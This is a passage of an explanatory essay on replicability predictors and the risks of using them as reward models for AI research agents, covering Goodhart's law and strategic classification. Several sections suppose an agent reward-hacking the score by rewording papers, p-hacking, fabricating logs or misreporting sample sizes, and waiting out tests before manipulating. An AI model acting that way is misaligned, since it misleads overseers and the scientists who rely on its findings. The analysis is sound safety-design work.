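# Which Replication Cues an AI Research Agent Can Game, and Which It Cannot

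## What replicability predictors measure and how well they work

A replicability predictor is a statistical model that uses a research paper and its metadata to estimate the probability that the paper's claim will replicate. Social scientists and computer scientists began publishing such models around 2019, after several large projects re-ran published experiments and roughly half failed to replicate. They meant the models to help editors decide what to publish, funders decide what to support, and researchers decide which findings to re-examine. A newer possibility is to use the same score to train a research agent, an AI system that plans, runs and writes up studies with little human help. The predictor would serve as the reward model (the model whose score trains an agent or selects among its outputs), and training would push the agent toward whatever raises the predicted chance of replication.

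Whether optimizing an agent for a replicability score produces better science depends on how the agent raises the score. Predictors work from cues, features of a paper such as its sample size, p-value, wording or authors' record. An agent can improve some cues only by running a stronger study, but it can improve others by editing the manuscript, which leaves the evidence no stronger. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. How much a builder stands to gain or lose depends first on how well these predictors work on ordinary papers, and their record there is more mixed than the early publications suggested.

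### Replication and its cost

Replication means testing a claim again on new data, while reproduction means rerunning the original analysis on the original data to see whether it gives the same numbers. The terms have not always been used this way, and psychology's best-known replication effort is called the Reproducibility Project. Reproduction exposes coding errors and misreported results, but it cannot expose a pattern that arose by chance in the original sample. Such a pattern will reproduce every time, then disappear when someone collects a new sample.

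The largest recent body of evidence on both comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE teams attempted replications for 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them by the most common criterion, a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. The effects also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Another SCORE analysis found that the programme's measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another. Checking that an agent's code reruns cleanly is therefore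 useful when deciding whether to reward the agent, but it cannot replace replication.

Replication is slow because a team must reconstruct the procedure, often with help from the original authors years later, then recruit participants and analyse new data. An individual psychology replication takes an average of 300 days from the claim date to the finished analysis, according to a University of Notre Dame summary of work by one of its faculty. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the agent produces in training, and no laboratory could replicate studies fast enough to supply those scores. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020) reports that a text-based predictor needs only minutes per paper.

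Human science already has the same problem. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated much of SCORE, notes that yearly publications rose from just under 4 million in 2000 to over 10 million in 2024, while the number of reviewers did not keep up. It expects AI-generated research to make evaluation the bottleneck, and a research agent in training would face that bottleneck at every step.

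### Building a predictor and grading it

Builders of replicability predictors start with papers whose claims somebody has already tried to replicate. They label each claim 1 if the replication succeeded and 0 if it failed, then turn each paper into a list of features. Some builders code facts about the study by hand, such as the sample size or the number of authors. Others feed in the text. The system that Pennsylvania State University built for SCORE did some of each. *AI for assessing confidence in published findings* (Rajtmajer, 2023) describes software that extracts semantic, bibliometric, author and statistical information from a paper. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that maps features to labels, and the builders test the rule on papers they did not use to fit it.

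This procedure doesn't require a feature to have any causal connection with replication. A feature that is merely more common in good studies is just as useful, as long as new papers resemble the old ones.

Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature, and a small example can explain both. Suppose a predictor scores four claims. It gives 0.8 and 0.4 to the two that later replicate, and 0.6 and 0.3 to the two that fail.

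The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated has a higher score than a randomly chosen claim that failed. The example contains four pairs of one replicated claim and one failed claim. The replicated claim at 0.8 scores higher than both failures, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than the failure at 0.3 but not the one at 0.6. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

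The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (predicted probability − outcome)²

Here the squared distances are 0.04, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.09, which average to about 0.21. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question always scores exactly 0.25, so 0.25 is the natural baseline to beat.

A predictor's Brier score can worsen while its AUC stays the same. Halving all four scores, for example, preserves their ranking, so the AUC remains 0.75, but the probabilities become too low and the Brier score worsens to 0.28, behind the lazy forecaster. Statisticians call the quality of the ranking discrimination and the accuracy of the probabilities calibration. Someone who uses a predictor only to pick the best of several drafts needs discrimination, while someone who sets a reward in proportion to the predicted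 probability needs calibration as well.

### The first models, 2019 to 2023

In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) pooled four replication projects in psychology and economics. After dropping cases with missing values, they had 131 original studies paired with replications, 56 of which had succeeded and 75 of which had failed. They coded a large set of features for each pair, without using theory to choose them, and compared several algorithms. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses a random subset of the features and sorts studies by a series of tests, such as whether the sample is below some size or whether the claim is about one variable or an interaction of two.

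The forest was cross-validated by repeatedly fitting it on four fifths of the data and testing it on the remaining fifth. Its AUC is given as 0.77 in the paper's abstract and as a median of 0.79 in the results section. It predicted about 70% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for predicting failure every time. It identified 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes. The paper also notes that the highest achievable accuracy is below 100%, because a replication is itself a noisy test. If every effect in a set were real and every replication had a 90% chance of detecting it, a perfect forecaster would still be wrong one time in ten.

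Cross-validated figures can overstate a model's accuracy, because researchers use them to choose among algorithms. Altmejd and colleagues therefore registered predictions for 21 replications of papers from *Nature* and *Science* before anyone had run them. The model got 71% right, with an AUC of 0.73, which is a good result on a very small sample. A prediction market, in which scientists trade contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, did better. Treating the contract price as a probability, the market's forecasts missed the outcomes by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.43 for the model's. They also built a second model to predict the size of the replicated effect relative to the original, but it explained only 7% of the variation in the 21 cases.

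They then removed groups of features to see which ones the accuracy depended on. Removing the discipline labels had almost no effect. Removing everything about the replication attempt, such as the seniority of the replicating team, also had almost no effect, probably because the replications were so similar in design. This matters for a reward model, which must score a new paper before any replication team exists. Using only the original effect size and p-value lowered the model's accuracy to about that of a linear model with all the features, which had a median AUC of 0.72. Most of the predictive accuracy therefore came from two numbers that the original authors report about their own study.

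Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, used the papers' prose instead. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of the business school where Uzzi teaches, describes the design. The team first used software to count which words appear next to each other in two million scientific abstracts, which gave each word a position in a numerical map of scientific writing. They then trained a model on the full text of 96 psychology papers, 60% of which had failed to replicate, and tested it on hundreds of other papers with known outcomes. It was between 65% and 78% accurate, depending on the test set. Models trained on the text beat models trained on the reported statistics. Uzzi suggested that a researcher with a half-conscious worry about an experiment reveals it in the writing, but this remains a conjecture because the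 team could not establish what patterns the model used.

Three years later, in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, the same group (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) expanded the training set to 388 papers with known outcomes and scored 14,126 more from six leading journals. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"* (2023) reports a mean score of 0.42 and a model accuracy of about 75%. A comparison table in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) lists an accuracy of 68% and an AUC of 0.74. The lower accuracy figure is safer to use. When Mottelson and Kontogiorgos rebuilt the model from the description and partial code, they got an accuracy of 63% and an AUC of 0.68. These rose to 70% and 0.76 after they removed duplicate papers from the data and retuned the model.

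By 2023, two quite different kinds of model had reached similar performance, about 70% correct with an AUC in the mid 0.70s, on sets of hundreds of papers at most.

### The objections of Crockett and colleagues

*The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), a letter led by the Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett, criticized the 2023 study in the journal that had published it. Two of the letter's signatories made the case at more length in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*.

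The critics first object that the training set of 388 papers is tiny by machine-learning standards, and that the 14,000 papers the model went on to score came from journals and subfields unlike those in the training set. Machine-learning models can lose accuracy when the test data differ even slightly from the training data. Wu and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and tested a model trained on one subfield on papers from another. The critics found that test insufficient because every paper in the training set came from a journal usually considered prestigious and was one that someone had judged important enough to replicate. They thought it even worse to use the model, as proposed, on studies too long or too unusual to repeat, because those studies are the most likely to be outliers.

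Their other objection is directly relevant to agents. The model had learned correlations between surface features of the text and the outcome of past replications, and an author can change surface features at will. The critics argued that once money or publication depends on the score, authors will adjust their style until the score is meaningless. AI Snake Oil offers no experiment to support this, but its argument assumes only that authors can change the features easily and have a reason to.

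Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) responded in the same journal with *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*, whose subtitle defends machine learning's "scientific significance and future impact on replicability research". AI Snake Oil complains that the reply took issue with one of the letter's citations instead of engaging with its substance. This is one side's account, so it deserves some discount. In the 2023 Kellogg Insight article, Uzzi describes a milder use of the tool than his critics feared, as an inexpensive source of information for researchers to combine with their own intuition. A predictor can tolerate a good deal of error in that advisory role, but it is much more vulnerable as an agent's reward, because no one checks the score against their own intuition before it takes effect.

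### SCORE's machines and the public challenge

The early models were mostly tested on outcomes from projects much like the ones that supplied their training data. SCORE offered a broader test, with claims from 62 journals in fields from criminology to marketing. Three teams built automated systems for it. Penn State built Synthetic Markets, in which software bots traded on whether a claim would replicate, the University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems matched the distribution of human experts' judgments modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

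This is partly because SCORE had plenty of expert judgments but few replication outcomes, so the teams built their systems to predict what experts would say about a claim. The experts themselves did reasonably well, reaching 76% and 78% accuracy under two methods of collecting their forecasts, by each method's best metric. The claims therefore contained useful information for people who read them, but the machines only approximated the overall pattern of the experts' answers and missed what separated claims that would replicate from claims that wouldn't. A reward model trained on reviewers' ratings could fail in the same way, and its builders would not notice until someone ran replications.

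The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to everyone with its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training and a set of new claims to score from 0 to 1. For each new claim, they saw the article's metadata, the sentence reporting the result, and the effect size and p-value where available. They could use any automated method, including large language models. The outcomes for the new claims were not yet public, so no model could have memorized them.

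None of the ten teams in the first round scored below the baseline of 0.25 (lower is better), though their best submissions beat random numbers, which score 0.33 on average. The Center then released the outcomes, and new teams joined. All 15 teams in the second round had a model that beat the baseline, as did 8 of 15 in the third.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
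| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of all claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Share that replicated, top-scored fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | about 78% | 61% |
| Share that replicated, bottom-scored fifth | | about 33% | 29% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and median accuracy from 0.51 to 0.63. It also reports that the top models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. But the median entry in early 2026 still had a lower AUC than Altmejd and colleagues reported for their random forest in 2019. The claims differ, so this doesn't prove that prediction has got worse, but it does suggest that the older figures were partly due to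 the narrow range of studies behind them. In the second round, the scores for claims that failed and claims that replicated also overlapped heavily, centring on 0.5 and near 0.6 respectively.

It is harder to say why the models did worse in the third round. The Center for Open Science splits the Brier score into the inherent uncertainty of the task, discrimination (which it calls resolution) and calibration. Uncertainty, which depends only on the overall replication rate, hardly changed. Discrimination worsened slightly. Calibration worsened more, at the top of the scale, where claims that the models rated near-certain to replicate did so far less often than the scores implied. The Center's suggested reasons are that the first two test sets came from SCORE and the third from a separate project on health behaviour, and that the overall replication rate fell to 46% after teams had trained on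 rounds where it was above 50%. With 41 claims, chance could also explain much of the decline. The Center has promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026.

Still, Crockett and her co-signatories had predicted a drop in performance on a new field. Where in the score range the drop occurred matters for agents, because training and selection both concentrate on high-scoring outputs. If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, the errors will fall among the outputs that training and selection favor.

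The top-scored fifth of claims gives a rough idea of how useful the current models could be as a filter. Keeping only those claims would have raised the replication rate from 55% to 78% in the second round and from 46% to 61% in the third. Those are useful gains for a process that takes seconds. The Center has a stricter standard for a viable tool, which is that models consistently score below 0.20. Andrew Tyner, a research scientist there, told The New York Times (2026) that SCORE's machine predictions were "still not that impressive", though he allowed that there might be something in them.

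### Papers that nobody wrote for the score

Every figure so far comes from published papers whose authors were not trying to score well on a replicability predictor. Those in SCORE's sample could hardly have been trying, since their papers appeared by 2018 and Altmejd and colleagues published their model at the end of 2019. The authors had other incentives, and many badly wanted small p-values, but none had changed a paper's length, phrasing or any other feature to influence a classifier.

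In their 2019 paper, Altmejd and colleagues imagine an editor who demands a fresh replication for any submission that scores below 0.7, and they estimate that only 10% of non-replicable findings would avoid replication. This estimate assumes that no one tailors a paper to raise its score. An agent that has run a weak study could write it up in fifty versions and submit the one that scores highest. If anything that varies between the versions affects the score, the share of weak findings above 0.7 will rise, but no one has measured by how much. Altmejd and colleagues foresaw a milder version of this among human scientists, who might shorten their papers because longer ones replicate less often.

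Uzzi has recommended something close to the agent's procedure, with good intentions. He told Kellogg Insight in 2020 that a scientist could run a draft through the algorithm, and that a bad answer would be a clue to "go back and retrace your steps". A conscientious researcher who gets a low score might collect more data, but might also reword the discussion section, see the score go up and stop there. If both changes produce the same cues, the algorithm gives them the same score. A person has professional pride and colleagues to weigh against the easier option, whereas an agent trained only on the score has just the difference in effort to consider.

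None of the evaluations above tested a predictor on papers that a research agent had written to score well on it, so they cannot show how far accuracy would fall on such papers. The evidence about which cues an agent can game is therefore indirect: what each cue predicts in papers by human authors, why it predicts it, and whether deliberately raising the cue also raises the chance that the finding will replicate.

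## How to tell whether changing a cue changes the chance of replication

A predictor's training data show how often papers with a given cue replicate. A builder who wants to reward an agent for that cue needs to know how often papers would replicate if the agent added the cue to all of them. The two rates can be far apart because the agent adds the cue to raise its score, whereas the authors in the training data had other reasons for writing as they did.

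### Observing a cue and setting it

Let R stand for a successful replication and X for a cue. The observed probability, P(R | X=x), is the replication rate among papers where the cue has the value x. The interventional probability, P(R | do(X=x)), is the rate that would result if someone set the cue to x in every paper. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who describes each variable by an equation that computes it from its causes and some noise. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value. This can change whatever the variable affects, but not the things that used to determine it.

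Suppose that, of 1,000 papers, half report careful studies, which replicate 80% of the time, and half report careless ones, which replicate 30% of the time. Detailed wording appears in 90% of the careful papers and 20% of the careless ones, and has no effect of its own on replication. The counts are as follows.

| | Detailed wording | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| Careful papers | 450, of which 360 replicate | 50, of which 40 replicate |
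| Careless papers | 100, of which 30 replicate | 400, of which 120 replicate |
| All papers | 550, of which 390 replicate (71%) | 450, of which 160 replicate (36%) |

A predictor trained on these papers would give a detailed paper a 0.71 chance of replicating and a vague one a 0.36 chance. Both figures would be right on average. Its AUC would be 0.68 and its Brier score 0.22, so it would look about as good as many of the real predictors.

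Now suppose an agent rewrites every paper in detailed prose. Every paper scores 0.71, but the studies are the same, so still only 550 of the 1,000 replicate. The observed probability was 71%, and the interventional probability is 55%. Since all the scores are equal, the AUC drops to 0.5. The Brier score worsens to 0.27, so a forecaster who always answers 0.5 would do better.

If the agent rewrites only the careless papers, which have the most to gain, vague papers become more likely to replicate than detailed ones. Of the 950 papers that are now detailed, 54% replicate, compared with 80% of the 50 that are still vague, all of which are careful. The predictor still scores vague papers at 0.36.

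Rewriting papers can also raise the score more than doing better research. If the agent made every study careful, and careful papers were still detailed 90% of the time, the true replication rate would rise from 55% to 80%. The average score would rise from 55% to only 67%, because a tenth of the papers would still be vague. Rewriting alone raises the average score to 71%. Even if care and rewriting took the same effort, an agent trained on this score would score higher by rewriting.

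### Why a cue predicts replication

Some cues predict replication because they improve the evidence. A study with more participants has more statistical power, and a significant result from it is less likely to be a fluke, so recruiting more people raises the chance of replication. The observed correlation can still hide a real effect like this. Altmejd and colleagues point out that a larger replication sample should make a true finding more likely to replicate, yet they found no such relationship in their model, perhaps because the replications were so alike or because the replicators had planned larger samples for weaker effects. A builder who kept only strongly correlated cues could therefore discard one that an agent should raise.

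Other cues predict replication because something else, such as care in the invented example, produces both the cue and the good evidence. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a real case from medicine. Mullainathan and Obermeyer searched medical records for predictors of stroke, and some of the best were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The model had mostly picked out people who use a lot of health care. Such people are more likely to have any condition on record, including a stroke, so we wouldn't expect cancelling colonoscopies to prevent strokes.

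Publication can also create a correlation by selecting for both the cue and the evidence. Suppose that of 100 manuscripts, 25 have both strong evidence and a surprising claim, 25 have only strong evidence, 25 have only a surprising claim, and 25 have neither. A journal publishes the 75 with at least one of these qualities. All 25 of its unsurprising papers have strong evidence, compared with 25 of its 50 surprising ones. A predictor trained on the journal would therefore give unsurprising claims higher scores, and an agent could exploit this by making a weak finding sound routine. The scores would be wrong even for an agent that never tried to exploit them, because no journal has filtered its manuscripts, and among unfiltered manuscripts only half of the unsurprising claims have strong evidence.

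A correlation doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that prefers applicants with many open-source contributions. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may simply contribute more. The company would see the same correlation either way, but its hiring rule would lead applicants to improve only in the first case.

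They also prove that a procedure for finding scoring rules that make agents improve could be used to find the direction of every causal link. The procedure would take data and a list of the agent's costs, then either return such a rule or report that none exists. Given two variables with a direct causal link, someone could treat one as the goal and set the costs so that agents can change only the other. The procedure would return a rule if the changeable variable causes the goal, and report that none exists if the causation runs the other way. One query per link would therefore recover every direction, which observational data alone generally cannot do. The proof assumes that some change to a cause can always improve its effect on average, which is true of many models but not all.

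Miller and colleagues don't consider this a barrier in principle, because experiments can supply the missing information. But more published papers alone won't reveal which cues are safe to reward. Altmejd and colleagues similarly say that their own model's correlations do not identify causal mechanisms, so changing research practices to suit the model could have unknown consequences.

### Four ways that optimization breaks a measure

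*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when someone optimizes it. Confusing correlation with causation is one of them, and all four can affect a replication cue.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest measured value also selects for a large error. If an agent runs fifty honest studies and submits the one with the largest reported effect, that study probably has a larger true effect than most, but chance probably inflated the reported effect too. If true effects and errors are normally distributed with equal variance, the chosen study's true effect will on average be only half as far above the mean as its reported effect. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but its severity depends on the kind of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's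 law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the distribution of the error's extreme values determines which form occurs, and that long tails favour the strong form. A predictor that is usually wrong by a few points, but occasionally gives a worthless paper near-certainty, would therefore be a poor reward, because an agent that searched hard enough would keep finding those papers.

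Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range where anyone has observed its relationship with the goal. Within the usual range of laboratory experiments, a larger sample means better evidence. An agent rewarded for sample size might analyse millions of scraped records instead of running experiments. Chance error would almost vanish, but any bias in how the records were produced would remain, and the result might not replicate in records from a source without that bias. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime and compare it to an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. They also describe a related failure in which the model is too simple outside its original range. For instance, a random forest sorts papers by cutoffs, so it would treat a one-page note much like the shortest articles in its training data.

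Causal Goodhart is what happened to detailed wording in the invented example. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions of it:

- **Metric manipulation** sets the measure directly, as when an agent rewrites the prose or a teacher alters students' grades.
- **Intervening on an intermediary** changes something that lies between the goal and the measure. If strong evidence makes authors confident and confidence makes their prose assertive, then instructing an agent to be confident will produce assertive prose whatever the evidence.
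- **Intervening on a shared cause** can improve the goal but use up the measure. If every study in the example became careful, detailed and vague papers would both replicate 80% of the time, and wording would predict nothing.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures how optimizing against a learned reward affects true quality. It gives the length of a chatbot's answers as a likely example of causal Goodhart. Informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

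In adversarial Goodhart, an agent's goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. One form, the cobra effect, is named after a story, perhaps untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this effect, the agent changes a cause of the measure that was constant or unobserved when the regulator studied the measure. The number of analyses behind a reported p-value is such a cause. A predictor is trained on papers by human authors, who have time for only a limited number of analyses per result, but an agent could run thousands and report the best.

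The causal test checks whether setting a cue changes the replication rate, so it detects causal Goodhart. If the cue were detailed wording, the test would show that 55% of papers replicate whether they are detailed or vague. The test does not detect regressional Goodhart. Effect size could pass because larger true effects are easier to replicate, but the largest of fifty reported effects would still owe part of its size to luck. The test detects extremal Goodhart only if it covers the values that an agent will reach. An experiment that raised sample sizes from 50 to 200 would not show the effect of raising them to two million.

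Whether the test catches adversarial Goodhart depends on how the tester changes the cue. The notation do(X=x) specifies the cue's final value but not how the cue reached it, and there are often several ways. A p-value can fall because the study recruited more participants or because the agent tried more analyses. A tester who only increased the sample would conclude that a low p-value is safe to reward, and an agent could then lower the p-value by trying more analyses.

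A cue that passes the test early in training may still fail later. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests that the variants tend to appear at increasing levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. It also notes that an adversary has reason to wait until the tests are over before it starts manipulating. The ordering is a rough generalization rather than a measured result, but it fits a caution in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the trends measured there may not hold for more capable models, because the models studied were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies.

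### When an agent improves and when it games

An agent that could fake a cue may still do honest work if faking takes more effort. Computer scientists study this choice in strategic classification, which began as a theory of people who face an automated decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with an example from school admissions. Students from homes with many books tend to succeed, so a school might want to consider the number of books in an applicant's home. Parents who learned of this could buy books that nobody reads.

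Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change their features, but each change reduces Contestant's payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and will make a change only if it reduces the payoff by less than 2. When several changes would work, Contestant makes the one with the smallest reduction. Suppose a research agent could pass a replicability threshold either by rewriting the paper, which reduces its payoff by 0.1, or by rerunning the study with a larger sample, which reduces it by 1.5. Both would be worth doing, but the agent would rewrite the paper.

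Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection, since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. A research agent would be unusually well placed to infer the rule because it receives a score for every output in training. The agent may also lack one reason that human cheats have to hold back. A spammer can look more respectable by removing a link to malware, but the message then loses its purpose. An agent trained only on a replicability score has no other purpose that a rewrite could defeat. Hardt and colleagues developed a method that accounts for this kind of loss and tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

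*Strategic Classification* treats every change to a cue as gaming, because Jury tries to judge Contestant as they were before the change. This suits a family that buys books it never reads, but not a researcher who collects a larger sample, which can make a finding more likely to replicate. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops the assumption that true outcomes stay fixed when features change, so a learner must anticipate both how the cues will change and how those changes will affect outcomes.

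Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a score can make an agent put its effort into useful work. Their main example is a student with limited effort, whose teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Each hour of studying adds 2 units toward both the test score and the homework score, while each hour of cheating on the test or copying the homework adds 3 units toward only that score.

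Suppose, using the same numbers, that an hour of a research agent's careful experimental work improves the paper's p-value and its description of the method by 2 units each. An hour of p-hacking improves only the p-value, by 3 units, and an hour of rewriting improves only the description, by 3 units. To match an hour of careful work on both cues, the agent would need 40 minutes of p-hacking and 40 minutes of rewriting, or 80 minutes in all. Careful work is therefore the better use of time if the score balances the two cues. If each unit is worth a fixed number of points, this holds when the p-value has between one third and two thirds of the total weight.

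Suppose rewriting then becomes ten times faster. The agent now needs 40 minutes of p-hacking and only 4 minutes of rewriting to match an hour of careful work, and can spend the other 16 minutes improving the cues further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no score that rises with its cues can then induce the agent to do any careful work, however the score weights or combines them. Their condition implies that adding a cue that only careful work can improve would help, if the score gave it enough weight.

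Kleinberg and Raghavan's model assumes that the evaluator knows how much each activity improves each cue, which nobody has measured for research agents. It also assumes that the agent chooses optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by letting agents misunderstand the scoring rule or the causal relationships among features. An agent trained by reinforcement learning might understand neither and still game the score, since training strengthens whatever behaviour raised it. The 2025 paper's agents also try only to pass with reasonably high probability, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's always want a higher score. A filter with a cutoff gives an agent less reason to keep raising its score than a reward proportional to the predicted probability of replication does.

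Miller and colleagues distinguish improvement from gaming in all these cases by subtracting the average true outcome before agents respond to a score from the average afterward. If the difference is positive, the score encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. In the wording example, rewriting every paper leaves the average at 55%, a difference of zero, while making every study careful raises it by 25 percentage points. Because the test uses an average, an agent that improved half of its studies and faked the other half would still count as improving.

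They also show that the causal test is incomplete unless it accounts for how much effort each change takes. A score based entirely on a cue that doesn't affect the outcome can still encourage improvement if changing the cue together with a real cause takes less effort than changing the cue alone. For example, a complete log of an experiment doesn't make the finding more likely to replicate. But if forging a convincing log takes more work than running the experiment, an agent trying to earn credit for the log will run the experiment.

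### Four classes of cue

To sort a cue into one of four classes, a builder has to find out whether the agent can change it, whether changing it affects the chance of replication, and whether the predictor uses the cue's true value or only the agent's report of it.

| Class | Example | What happens when an agent raises the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Change that improves the evidence | A larger sample, confirmed from the data | The chance of replication rises |
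| Cosmetic change | More detailed wording | Only the score rises |
| Feature the agent cannot alter | The field of a question that someone else assigned | The agent has nothing to raise |
| True quantity that can be misreported | A sample size taken from the manuscript | The chance of replication rises if the sample grew, but not if only the reported number did |

A cue's class can depend on how the predictor obtains it. A sample size counted from the data can be a safe cue, but the number printed in the paper is reliable only if the agent reports it honestly. Reported numbers can differ widely from those obtained another way, as they did when the government set targets for emergency waiting times in English hospitals in the 2000s. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey cited by Thomas and Uminsky, only 69% of patients said they were. Some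 hospitals also met the targets in ways that didn't help patients, such as making them queue in ambulances. Checking a reported number catches false reports, but someone still has to find out how the agent achieved a true one.

The closest precedent for cosmetic changes is automatic essay grading, which at least 22 American states use, according to Thomas and Uminsky. The software mainly measures features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and it gives good scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. It also scored essays from students in mainland China higher than expert graders did, possibly because the students had memorized passages. A replicability predictor that scores prose has a different goal, but its builders can't assume it would detect impressive wording that no study supports.

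An agent cannot game features it cannot alter, but those features also give it no reason to improve. Kleinberg and Raghavan make this point about evaluation in general. Features the agent cannot alter can still distort choices between papers, for example if an author's reputation raises the scores of weak and strong studies alike.

In 2019, Altmejd and colleagues predicted how scientists would respond to a replicability score, and expected good, harmless and harmful effects. Their example of a good effect concerns interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Interactions replicated less often in their data, so scientists might stop searching for them or test them with more powerful designs. More power would improve the evidence. Avoiding interactions might too, but they also warn that the low replication rate could be partly spurious, because the replications may have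 had too little power to detect interactions. An agent that avoided interactions to raise its score might therefore miss true findings.

Their harmless example is scientists shortening papers to raise the score. If the quality of the research stayed the same, length would gradually become less useful for predicting replication. This cosmetic change would do little harm if everyone made it and the score were only one of an editor's sources of information. It would do more harm in training an agent. Until someone retrained the predictor, shortened papers on weak studies could outscore longer papers on strong ones, and training would reinforce cutting text.

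A model that uses the gender composition or seniority of a team could discriminate against some authors. Removing these variables would reduce accuracy only slightly, but other features could carry the same information, so the discrimination might continue.

A cue can also move from one class to another when changing it becomes easier or newly possible for an agent. Most human authors would find it laborious to fabricate a convincing experiment log, so asking for one favours people who ran the experiment. If an agent can fabricate a log in seconds, the same request rewards fabrication unless someone can check the log against an independent record. Similarly, an agent assigned a question cannot change its field, but one that chooses its own questions can pick a field with a high replication rate. Its findings might then replicate more often, but the agent would be no better at research and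 might neglect more useful questions.

Making research easier can have the opposite effect. Repeating a simulation takes a software agent much less effort than recruiting another group of participants takes a psychologist. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the outcome depends on how quickly each activity improves the cues relative to the others. If rewriting, p-hacking and careful work all became ten times faster, matching an hour of careful work would again take 80 minutes. A classification based on what human authors find easy or difficult therefore needs new estimates of the effort each activity takes the agent, updated whenever its abilities or tools change.

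## Wording and rhetorical style

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite whole research papers for about $0.25 each. Few experiments are that cheap to repeat, so an agent rewarded for its wording will usually find it easier to rewrite a paper than to strengthen the study. In the invented example of detailed wording, rewriting brought every paper's predicted chance of replication to 71% while the true rate stayed at 55%. How far an agent could mislead a real predictor this way depends on what information from the text the predictor uses and why wording predicts replication.

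### How text becomes features

The simplest way to turn prose into numbers is to count words. Each word in the vocabulary gets a column, which records how many times the word appears in each paper. A common refinement called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives less weight to words that appear in most papers, so "the" gets almost no weight and "priming" gets more.

Word embeddings, which Yang and colleagues made from scientific abstracts, give each word a numerical position, with words that appear in similar contexts placed close together. The builder then averages the positions of all the words in a paper, which discards word order. "The drug group improved and the placebo group did not" has the same average as "The placebo group improved and the drug group did not", though the two sentences make opposite claims.

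Psychologists have also compiled lists of words that they associate with states of mind. The best-known program that uses such lists, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), had 92 overlapping lists in its 2015 version, for categories such as certainty, anxiety and positive emotion. It calculates what share of a text's words belong to each list. Readability formulas combine sentence length with the number of syllables per word and ignore meaning. Narrative measures score how closely a text follows the usual arc of a story, which sets the scene early, builds a conflict and then resolves it.

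### The language of studies that replicate

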